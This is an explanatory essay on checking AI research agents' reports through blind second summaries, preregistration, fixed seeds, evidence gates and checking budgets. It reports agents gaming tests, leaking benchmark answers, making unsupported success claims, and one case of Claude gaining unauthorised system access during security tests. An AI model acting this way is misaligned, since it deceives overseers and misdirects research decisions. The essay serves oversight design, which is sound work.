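The summarizer needs the logs and raw outputs of every run, because a summary of the report can't contain what the report leaves out. Access can also be incomplete without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The scan relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. In August, staff assembling material for METR found those transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. A second reader given only the first collection would also have missed the fourth incident. A script should therefore copy the files for every run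 straight from storage, so that the executor can't choose which ones the summarizer sees.

The summarizer also shouldn't see the first report. Yun and colleagues found that models rated a treatment more highly after reading another model's summary of a spun abstract, so a slanted headline can easily carry over into a second summary. Withholding the final report isn't enough, because the log usually contains drafts of it and the agent's explanations for its choices. One solution is to remove the drafts and hold back the agent's written reasoning until the summarizer has finished a first version from the commands, code and outputs. The summarizer should then read the reasoning, since a remark such as "this file looks short" may appear nowhere else.

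If the executor chooses the summarizer, it may in effect choose the verdict. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, asked four current models to review the same 200 articles from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles, and another did so for all of them. These recommendations don't show which model was right, because good journals also publish flawed papers. Hamroun then planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each manuscript, and the share each model caught ranged from 17.0% to 60.5%.

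An executor that can't choose a lenient model could still commission several summaries and pass on the most favorable one, much as the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study cited their most lenient reviewer. Suppose three summarizers each have a two-thirds chance of noticing a fault, independently of one another. At least one will miss it 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, of the time, which gives the executor a clean summary to show. An agenda-setter who reads all three summaries will miss the fault only if all three summarizers do, or (1/3)³, about 4%, of the time.

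The summarizer should have no stake in the result. Someone who proposed change B or will lead the follow-up project clearly has one. A model may have something similar if its training rewarded summaries that people liked. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risks from Claude models. That review may contain useful criticism, but it should not count as an outside opinion.

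Outside reviewers can have a stake too. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access and tokens (the units used to measure model use), according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics have questioned whether METR can serve as a check on Anthropic while it depends on the company's cooperation. An agenda-setter inside a lab can avoid this problem by guaranteeing that the second summarizer keeps its access whatever it finds.

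### Rivals with opposite interests

Milgrom's salesman reveals everything because the buyer assumes the worst about anything he leaves out. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts found that competition can sometimes protect a buyer who simply believes what she is shown. This works when, for every wrong decision she might make, at least one informed party prefers the right decision and can prove what it is. That party gains by producing its evidence, so no wrong decision can last.

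If the agenda-setter is about to give the next round of computing time to change B, a team that wants the same computers for something else would gladly show her the average of all 20 seeds. She doesn't need to be suspicious or know how many runs there were. But if both parties gain from the same mistake, as two agents trained to produce exciting results might, the second doesn't help and the reader has to be sceptical again.

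A rival who finds only some of the evidence still helps. In the earlier model of disclosure, an agent that has nothing to report 25% of the time hides every result with a quality below one third. It has a result and hides it in 25% of all cases. Now add a rival who wants change B to look bad and who finds two-thirds of the results, regardless of their quality. Let q be the chance that the agent has no result, and let k be the chance that there is a result but the rival misses it. Here q is 0.25 and k is 0.75 × 1/3, which is also 0.25. The agent is again indifferent at the threshold t, where

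k·t² + 2q·t − q = 0

which gives a threshold of 0.41. The agent now hides slightly better results than before, because silence looks more innocent when the rival is silent too. But a result exists and stays hidden in only k·t, or about 10%, of all cases, down from 25%.

### Shared blind spots

This calculation assumes that what the rival misses is independent of what the agent leaves out, which may be false if both are language models. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) argues that autonomous agents can be copied and can reproduce shared systematic errors, so rules that work for human scientists may not work for them.

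Two studies from 2025 measured how similar models' errors are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer tended to make more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Goel, Strüber and colleagues, found that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved. Both studies used older models and mostly short questions with known answers, so they are only indirect evidence about faults in a long research log.

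Shared blind spots matter more for some omissions than for others. If the executor noticed the truncated test file and kept quiet, another copy of the same model has a good chance of noticing it as well. If the executor never noticed, the copy may not either. Suppose the executor and the summarizer each miss a share m of all faults, and their misses have a correlation of ρ. The summarizer will then miss this share of the faults that the executor overlooked:

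m + ρ·(1 − m)

The table shows the result for a summarizer that misses a third of all faults.

| Correlation between the two models' misses | Share of the executor's overlooked faults that the summarizer also misses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.75 | 83% |
| 1 | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.5, a weaker model whose misses were independent of the executor's would be the better choice if it missed half of all faults, but the worse choice if it missed three-quarters. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite research that also suggests a reviewer from a different model can find errors that a reviewer from the same model misses, but that its ability matters as much as its independence. Nobody will know the exact correlation for their own models, so a sensible default is the most capable model from a different developer.

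A second summary by a different model is still based on the same files, so it can repeat errors in them. If the grading program counts refusals as honest answers, for example, each summary will repeat that mistake unless the model writing it reads the answers as well as the grades.

### The 936 AI scientists

In a large experiment in 2026, agents could check one another's research for twelve weeks. Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues describe it in *A Society of AI Scientists*, published in November on the research platform alphaXiv, and Maier (2026) gives a detailed account in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. People in 35 laboratories provided hardware, budgets and research topics but were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. The 936 agents, about two-thirds of them running on Claude models, wrote 936 studies and exchanged around 9,500 messages in chat rooms they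 had created. Most of the experiments used small language models with publicly available weights, so other agents could check results by running the code.

According to Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học*, the laboratories themselves reported how much people had intervened, and nobody fully verified their reports.

Many of the results reflect well on the agents. Twenty of the 62 agents in the first laboratory openly withdrew or revised their own claims before publishing, making 32 corrections in all, many within hours. One agent's correction, quoted by Times Higher Education, began "IMPORTANT CORRECTION TO MY OWN HEADLINE". Only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Once negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, other agents cited both equally often. This suggests that agents' bias towards good news depends partly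 on what the people running them reward.

The agents also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,000 per study, to the output files behind them. Agents audited headline findings by recomputing them from the saved files, and they reproduced every claim they tested. The papers in *Into the Unknown* did far worse, though the tasks and checks were different. A second reader can use the links to find the file behind a number, but still has to check that the number describes the right run.

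Two Gemini models also compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar papers by people, without knowing who had written which. They rated the agents' papers about two points higher out of ten for experimental rigour and for how well the claims matched the evidence, and the human papers slightly higher for novelty and significance. The agents' overall lead came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

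The Gemini judges read only the text, and other parts of the study cast doubt on text-only judging. Ahmad and colleagues tested 21 configurations of text-only judges on papers whose words they had scrambled, and all 21 failed this basic check.

The clearest comparison between reading papers and running code comes from a journal that one laboratory founded in the final week. Its AI referees, who read only the text, produced 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. When the referees had to stop because credits had run out, the agent serving as editor read the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes, it had found a serious problem in each:

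- A program meant to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
- A prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover.
- A script overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer.

Less than two minutes after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked benchmark answers and withdrew the paper. Without the leaked answers, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

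In a test, the text-only referees identified the flaw in 11 of 16 flawed drafts. But they raised the same objection to ten of the 16 corrected drafts, because those drafts mentioned the limitation. The editor could therefore learn almost nothing from the objection about whether the agent had fixed the problem. The referees were also penalising agents for disclosing a weakness, which discourages fuller reports.

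Testing made the referees' criticisms much more useful. A guest editor turned 276 of them into scripts and ran these on the papers' data. The headline conclusion did not hold up in 77 of 156 tests of major criticisms (49%) and 24 of 120 tests of minor ones (20%). Several criticisms can concern the same paper, so these figures don't mean that half of the papers were wrong. They suggest that an objection from a text-only reader is worth testing before anyone acts on it. Testing only the major criticisms would have missed 24 of the 101 that overturned a conclusion.

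Running the code did less to improve how the agents interpreted their results. Among 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed. Some agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries. They once plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which occur when a service refuses excess requests, as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Many agents ran on the same model families and shared blind spots, so one agent's agreement with another was weak evidence that a finding was correct.

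### A second judge and an AI verifier

A second judge can agree with the first about which work is better but disagree about how much of it should pass. GPT-6 Astra judged all the submissions in *Into the Unknown*, including its own, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a model from another developer regrade 30 of them with the official prompt and rubric. When the agents were grouped by developer, both judges ranked the groups in the same order, but the second judge passed twice as many submissions.

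The matching order is some reassurance that GPT-6 Astra didn't simply favour OpenAI's agents. The sample was too small to show that the order would hold across the whole benchmark, or that the judges differed in strictness because of who developed them. An agenda-setter who commissions a second summary should avoid asking whether the first report is "acceptable", because the answer may depend mostly on which model gives it. They could instead ask a question that two summarizers can both get right, such as "What was the average gain from change B over all 20 seeds?"

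Alfaqeeh and colleagues also compared their rule-based claim-to-evidence checker with a language model given the same evidence. The language model confirmed more of the traceable numbers, but it also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. They recommend using both. The rule-based checker could certify what it can, and the language model could check the rest. A person with limited time should then check the numbers that only the language model accepted, because those are more likely to come from the wrong run.

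### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Withheld material can also change an experienced human reviewer's view. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Three METR researchers assessed that conclusion using the internal version of the report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

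METR's best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. A reader of the public version could have reached the same conclusion while trusting the monitoring more than METR did. That difference will matter for the next decision, because limited capabilities offer less protection as models improve.

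The review was far from fully independent. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they depended on its author's choices about what to include. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It did neither, and METR made minor changes after the company's feedback but kept its conclusions.

METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risks of AI automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review was part of METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic's research, which took four researchers 11 weeks, according to Mother Jones.

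In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that third-party verification is valuable but not enough. She worries that discussion of it has moved faster than the science. There are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could easily check. Readers then have to rely on the reviewer's judgement, which they can't inspect. A second summary of change B has the same weakness if it gives only a verdict. The agenda-setter should ask for the run or log line behind each important sentence, so that they can check the summarizer too.

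### Choosing between three kinds of second account

The agenda-setter can commission a blind second summary, ask a model to argue against the executor's conclusion, or give a person full access. The evidence on these options comes from different tasks, so the comparison below is rough.

| Design | Main cost | Most likely to catch | Most likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind second summary | Model time to read the logs and outputs, and a few minutes to compare two accounts | Unreported runs and headlines that the full results don't support | Faults that both models overlook |
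| Summary told to argue the opposite | Similar model time, plus the time to test its objections | Weak assumptions behind the favoured result | Reasons to believe the result, and faults it can't recognise |
| Human with full access | Days to months of expert time | Experiments that don't answer the agenda-setter's question | Rare faults in logs too long to read in full |

A blind summary should be the default, because it needs little human time and directly tests whether the executor's account follows from the data. The summarizer should receive the original question and the plan, but no hint about which change the executor recommended. For change B, a summarizer with all 80 scores would probably report an average gain of about zero, and the agenda-setter would then ask where the executor's 1.5 points came from.

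An agent writing a summary that argues the opposite has to see the executor's conclusion, so it can't work blind. Instructing it to disagree creates the rival that Milgrom and Roberts assumed. The agent might point out that the test sets contain only trivia questions, which a neutral summary could mention without drawing any conclusion. But instructions can strongly influence what an agent finds, as they did in Bertran and colleagues' study. An agent told to argue against a sound result will probably find something to say, so every objection should come with a script or a named run that could prove the objection wrong. If an objection fails that test, the agenda-setter can drop it.

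A person does not always read better than a model. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews of articles beat reviews by well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. They also cite mixed results from elsewhere. Human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT on 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, but editors at a cardiology journal preferred AI reviews on five of seven criteria. These studies compare reviews of manuscripts, so they provide little evidence about whether a person or a model would be better at finding a hidden run in a log.

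People are most useful when it is hard to decide what a result means, since the 936 agents were weakest at interpretation. A person can also ask the executor follow-up questions and request a new run. Few labs could spend anything close to METR's 11 weeks on an ordinary experiment, but an expert could spend an afternoon with the two summaries and the files behind their disagreements. The expert should also look at a few randomly chosen runs on which the summaries agree, because both may have missed the same problem.

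## Setting the reporting rules before the next experiments

An agenda-setter who checks a finished report has to work out which choices the executor made and why. For the next experiment, the agenda-setter can settle many such choices before the first run, when nobody knows which option would make the result look better.

### Five rules that remove choices

The agenda-setter could set these rules:

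1. The software records every run automatically before it starts.
2. The plan names one main measure and says how the agent will choose the result to report.
3. The headline figure comes from fresh seeds, which the agent runs only after the method is final.
4. The agent lists every failure and every departure from the plan, or states that there were none.
5. The agenda-setter picks runs at random and checks their raw outputs.

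*LoopTitan* (Tian, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a working register. Over 36 days, AI agents ran experiments on the design of language models under rules that the researchers had approved. The system recorded each run before it got any computing time, and nobody could change the recorded settings afterwards. The register contains 482 runs, including 31 that failed or were stopped. Agents could repeat a run after an infrastructure failure, but never because its result looked wrong. A program compared the runs with the plan using the runs' own records, "never an agent's report". In the 60-run example, such a register would have 60 entries no matter what the agent wrote.

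*rTaste* (2026), a test of agents' research judgement, is a useful template for specifying the main measure. Before an experiment, it requires the agent to state "the single number the experiment reports", how it will calculate that number and what value would confirm the hypothesis. The agent must also specify the number of repetitions and the files that will hold the raw outputs. The agenda-setter should approve the measure, because the agent might otherwise pick one that is easy to improve.

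Stating the measure in advance doesn't protect against a lucky seed. Tian and colleagues predicted that one adjustment to training would lower a model's error by more than 2 thousandths of a bit per byte of text. On the single seed they had registered, the error fell by 4.0 thousandths, so the prediction held. Over three seeds, it fell by only 1.4 thousandths, which was within the noise.

An agent can also try an experiment first and register the plan afterwards. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) point out in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that registration protects a study only if the data don't exist yet. This is a problem for research that uses language models as measuring tools, since anyone can query a released model as often as they like before registering. They propose running the final analysis on the first suitable model released after registration.

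They tested this on two questions with no real effect to find, such as whether people ate fewer calories on the second of two ordinary days. They took prompts and settings that had produced a false effect with one model and tried them on the next model. The false effect disappeared in about 73% of cases for each question, and in six of seven cases in a further, preregistered test. Some false effects survived, presumably because a leading prompt can bias more than one model.

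The required list of failures makes it harder for an agent to hide a problem by leaving it out. If a run crashed, the agent must either list it or falsely write "no runs failed", which the reader can check against the register.

Few research agents work under all of these rules. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined the published descriptions of 24 systems. Two-thirds disclosed how many attempts the system made and how it selected results, but only 38% released the seeds or records needed to repeat a run. The two-thirds figure is rough, because two people who separately classified ten of the systems agreed about this disclosure only 60% of the time.

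### Trial registration and registered reports

Medical researchers have had to follow similar rules for years. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had registered a main outcome in advance, but all 25 later trials had. The share that found a significant benefit on the main outcome fell from 57% (17 of 30) to 8% (2 of 25).

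Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than their main outcome. If researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, these later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones. An agent makes the same kind of choice when it leads with test set 3 because change B did best there.

Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show that registration caused the decline. All the trials began registering at about the same time, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have contributed. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin found little support for two other explanations. Researchers compared treatments with a placebo about as often in both periods, and industry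 sponsorship, which was very common in the later trials, would be expected to produce more positive results.

Psychology journals have gone further with registered reports, in which reviewers assess the plan and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers. Of the ordinary papers, 96% reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of the registered reports. Some of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, and such replications might fail more often, but excluding direct replications raised the figure only to 50%, according to the preprint.

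This study did not directly test whether the format reduces bias either. Researchers choose whether to submit a registered report and may prefer the format for hypotheses they already doubt. *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O'Mahony, 2023) matched each of 170 registered reports with two similar ordinary papers and again found less support for hypotheses in the registered reports. Matching makes differences in subject a less likely explanation for the gap, but it can't rule out differences between the researchers.

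Registered reports also remove much of the reward for a positive result, because the journal agrees to publish before the results are known. Whoever sets an agent's research agenda can do the same by telling the agent and its evaluators that a clear finding of no effect counts as success.

A vague plan seems to achieve little. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, analysed 15,992 test statistics from economics experiments. They found that many registrations had no analysis plan, or one too vague to constrain the researchers. In the working-paper version, registration alone made no meaningful difference to the pattern of results, but registered studies with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less p-hacking. A plan such as "We will test whether change B improves honesty" is therefore too vague, because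 the agent can still choose the test sets, the seeds and how to combine them.

### Fixed seeds and evidence gates for agents

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026) describes the rules for claiming a record in a contest between agents. In 153 sessions lasting up to eight days, agents based on 18 models tried to train a small language model to an error of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. To claim a record, an agent had to train with its method eight times, using seeds it could not change. A script accepted the claim only if the average error was below 3.27859. A method whose true average error was no better than 3.28 would pass by luck about once in a thousand times.

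Prime Intellect, an AI company, introduced these constraints because agents in earlier experiments had manipulated the number of samples to pass the statistical test and had stopped runs too early. Under the new rules, an AI monitor produced hundreds of reports without finding any cheating, and the company eventually switched the monitor off. The company had expected the best models not to cheat anyway, and it didn't run the same models without the rules, so it is unclear how much the rules helped prevent cheating.

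Prime Intellect's stricter test raised the starting method's step count slightly, from the 3,250 that the public leaderboard had accepted to 3,290. The extra 40 steps are about 6% of the gap between 3,250 and the human record of 2,600.

Fixed seeds stop an agent from resubmitting the same method until it draws lucky seeds. But an agent could still try many methods on the same eight seeds and keep one that happens to score well on them. An agenda-setter can prevent both by drawing the seeds only after the agent has submitted its final method.

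Prime Intellect applied a looser standard to its own comparison of the models. It started at least three sessions for most models and continued the best one after about 24 hours. Two sessions with the same model typically differed by about 54 steps at that point, so the best of three would beat the model's average by roughly 40 steps by luck alone. The company discloses this procedure, so readers can allow for it.

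Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, tested a system that accepts an agent's claim only with evidence that a program can check. Before the experiment, an approval gate checks that the agent has specified a run identifier, the measures and the files it will produce. Afterwards, a verification gate looks up the run in a database to confirm that it exists and finished, and that the files are there. With neither gate, the agent claimed success on all eight tasks, and none of the claims had the required evidence. Chen reports false-claim rates of 25% with the verification gate alone and zero with both gates. The full system took 26 minutes instead of 24.

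This is a very small test. Each task took between two and eight minutes, and the agent attempted each one once, using only Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Chen argues that one attempt is enough because a run identifier either exists or doesn't, but an agent may make a false claim on one attempt and not on the next. The 25% figure also overstates the approval gate's importance. In both cases behind that figure, the verification gate had already rejected the claim, and the approval gate would only have caught the problem earlier. The paper's tables are also inconsistent about whether the verification gate alone confirmed five tasks or six.

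Even on a larger scale, EviBound would not catch the false gain from change B. It checks each run separately, so the best of 20 scores would pass because it comes from a real, finished run with all its files. The check on measures is optional and tests only whether a value falls within an expected range, which in Chen's example is any validation loss between 0 and 5. This kind of gate helps catch claims about work the agent never did, but an agenda-setter who worries about selection also needs the register and the fresh seeds.

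### A report form for the 60 runs

A one-page form can combine the five rules. The agenda-setter and the agent agree on the middle column before the first run. Afterwards, a script fills in the run counts and checks the length of every test file, the agenda-setter records the spot check, and the agent completes the rest. In this version, the agenda-setter has decided that a larger model is worth training only for a gain of at least one point.

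| Item | Agreed before the first run | Filled in after the last run |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Train a larger model with a change that passes the fresh-seed test | No change passed |
| Main measure | Average gain in honesty over the unchanged model, in points, across all four test sets and all 20 seeds | A: 0.0; B: +0.1; C: −0.1 |
| Selection rule | Test the change with the highest average on five fresh seeds | Change B |
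| Fresh-seed test | Average gain of at least 1.0 point | −0.1 points; failed |
| Runs | 60, plus five on fresh seeds | 65 started, 65 finished, none excluded |
| Failures and departures | Crashes, exclusions, changes of plan and incomplete test files | Six runs used a truncated test file; the agent rescored all six on the full file |
| Strongest contrary result | One result, with the number of comparisons | B gained 0.4 points on test set 3, the largest of 12 differences |
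| Do the data fully support the conclusion? | Yes, no or cannot tell | Yes, for gains of one point or more; cannot tell for very small gains |
| Spot check | Ten runs that the agenda-setter draws at random | All ten matched their raw outputs |

The false gain of 1.5 points has disappeared because the agreed measure uses all the scores, while the agent had taken only the highest score on each test set. If the agent had ignored the selection rule and recommended change B because of its best scores, it would still have had to report the fresh-seed result, which is close to zero. The form also shows the truncated files, because the script counts the questions.

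With five fresh seeds, a change with no effect would reach the one-point threshold at most about once in 400 attempts. A change with a true gain of 1.5 points would pass at least 92% of the time, but one with a true gain of exactly 1.0 would fail half the time. An agenda-setter who doesn't want to miss a gain of that size could lower the threshold or run more seeds.

### Dividing a limited checking budget

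Even with a form, someone has to do the spot checks and read some of the logs. An agenda-setter with many reports and little time should spend most of it where a wrong report would do the most damage. If L is the loss from acting on a wrong report, p the chance that the report is wrong in a way that changes the decision, c the chance that a check would reveal this, and h the hours the check takes, then the expected saving per hour is

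p · c · L ÷ h

The table applies this to three reports, with losses measured in GPU-hours. The probabilities are invented, but a lab could estimate p by closely auditing a random sample of past reports.

| Report and check | L | p | c | Time | Expected saving per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change B, before training a larger model: count runs and questions | 5,000 | 20% | 50% | 15 minutes | 2,000 |
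| A negative result that would end a project: count runs and questions | 1,000 | 10% | 50% | 15 minutes | 200 |
| Change B, if the count finds nothing: an expert reads the files | 5,000 | 11% | 60% | 4 hours | 83 |
| A request for 20 more seeds: count runs and questions | 40 | 20% | 50% | 15 minutes | 16 |
| The negative result, if the count finds nothing: an expert reads the files | 1,000 | 5% | 60% | 4 hours | 8 |

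In five hours, the agenda-setter can do the first four checks. If an hour of the expert's time is worth 40 GPU-hours, only the first three are worth doing. The quick count comes first for every report because it takes so little effort. An expert's time should go to change B, where the next decision commits a lot of resources.

The ranking doesn't depend much on the exact probabilities. One report might be two or three times as likely to be wrong as another, but the stakes of the decisions that follow can differ by a factor of 100. If no plausible result would change the decision, L is zero and the agenda-setter can skip the check.

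Some losses are hard to express in GPU-hours. If a lab might release a model because it was reported to be less deceptive, the cost of the training run is a poor measure of the harm that could follow. The agenda-setter should require an expert check for such decisions, whatever the result of the calculation.

It is also worth spending perhaps a tenth of the checking time on reports chosen at random. Otherwise nobody will learn how often the minor reports are wrong, and an agent that can predict which reports won't be checked has less reason to be careful with them. Small errors can also become serious if later experiments build on them.

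### Exploration, box-ticking and unlisted anomalies

Fixed rules need to cover only the headline, so researchers can still follow up unexpected results, which is how many good findings are made. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), the agent commits its plans before running the experiments that use them, and marks each claim as exploratory or not. It can pursue a surprise as long as it labels the result. In the change B example, the gain on test set 3 could become the main measure of a new experiment with new seeds.

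Prime Intellect's agents also had plenty of freedom before they claimed a record. The stronger ones tested borderline ideas on three seeds and ran eight only when the result looked promising. They also retried ideas that had failed earlier, and one retry by Claude Opus 5 led to a new record. But weaker agents discarded small gains that didn't meet the standard on their own, although several together might have added up. A form with only "passed" and "failed" could encourage this, which is a good reason to keep a line for promising results that aren't yet conclusive.

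Box-ticking is harder to prevent. An agent can complete every line of a form and still mislead the reader, for instance by describing a convenient change of plan as a bug fix. Jixiang Luo's *XScientist* (2026) proposes a permanent record of an agent's attempts, decisions and negative results, but warns against treating a passed integrity check as scientific truth. Agents may also leave a form incomplete despite instructions, as the missing records in *Into the Unknown* showed. Software should therefore fill in whatever it can, and the agenda-setter should choose the fresh seeds and the sample of runs. The agenda-setter should also expect to revise the rules when an agent finds a way around them, as Prime Intellect did.

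The executor also still has some say over what counts as an anomaly. The agenda-setter can reduce this discretion by defining anomalies so that a script can find them:

- a run that ends without a score
- a score that covers fewer questions than planned
- a setting that differs from the plan
- a score more than three standard deviations from the average for that change and test set

Among 240 scores that vary only by chance, the last test would flag fewer than one on average. A truncated file that raised a score by five points would make it about six standard deviations too high, which would stand out clearly. Tian and colleagues' program goes further and reports every undeclared difference between runs. The agents must then take those differences to the researchers, who decide what to do.

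No list covers faults that nobody has thought of. For example, a script that checks the length of the test files won't reveal that all the questions are trivia. *ResearchLoop* (2026), a system for managing AI-assisted research, records what the evidence supported and what remains unresolved at the end of each round, so the next round starts with those open questions. If a human or a second model finds a new kind of fault, the agenda-setter can add it to the list before the next experiment and have a script check the old runs for it.
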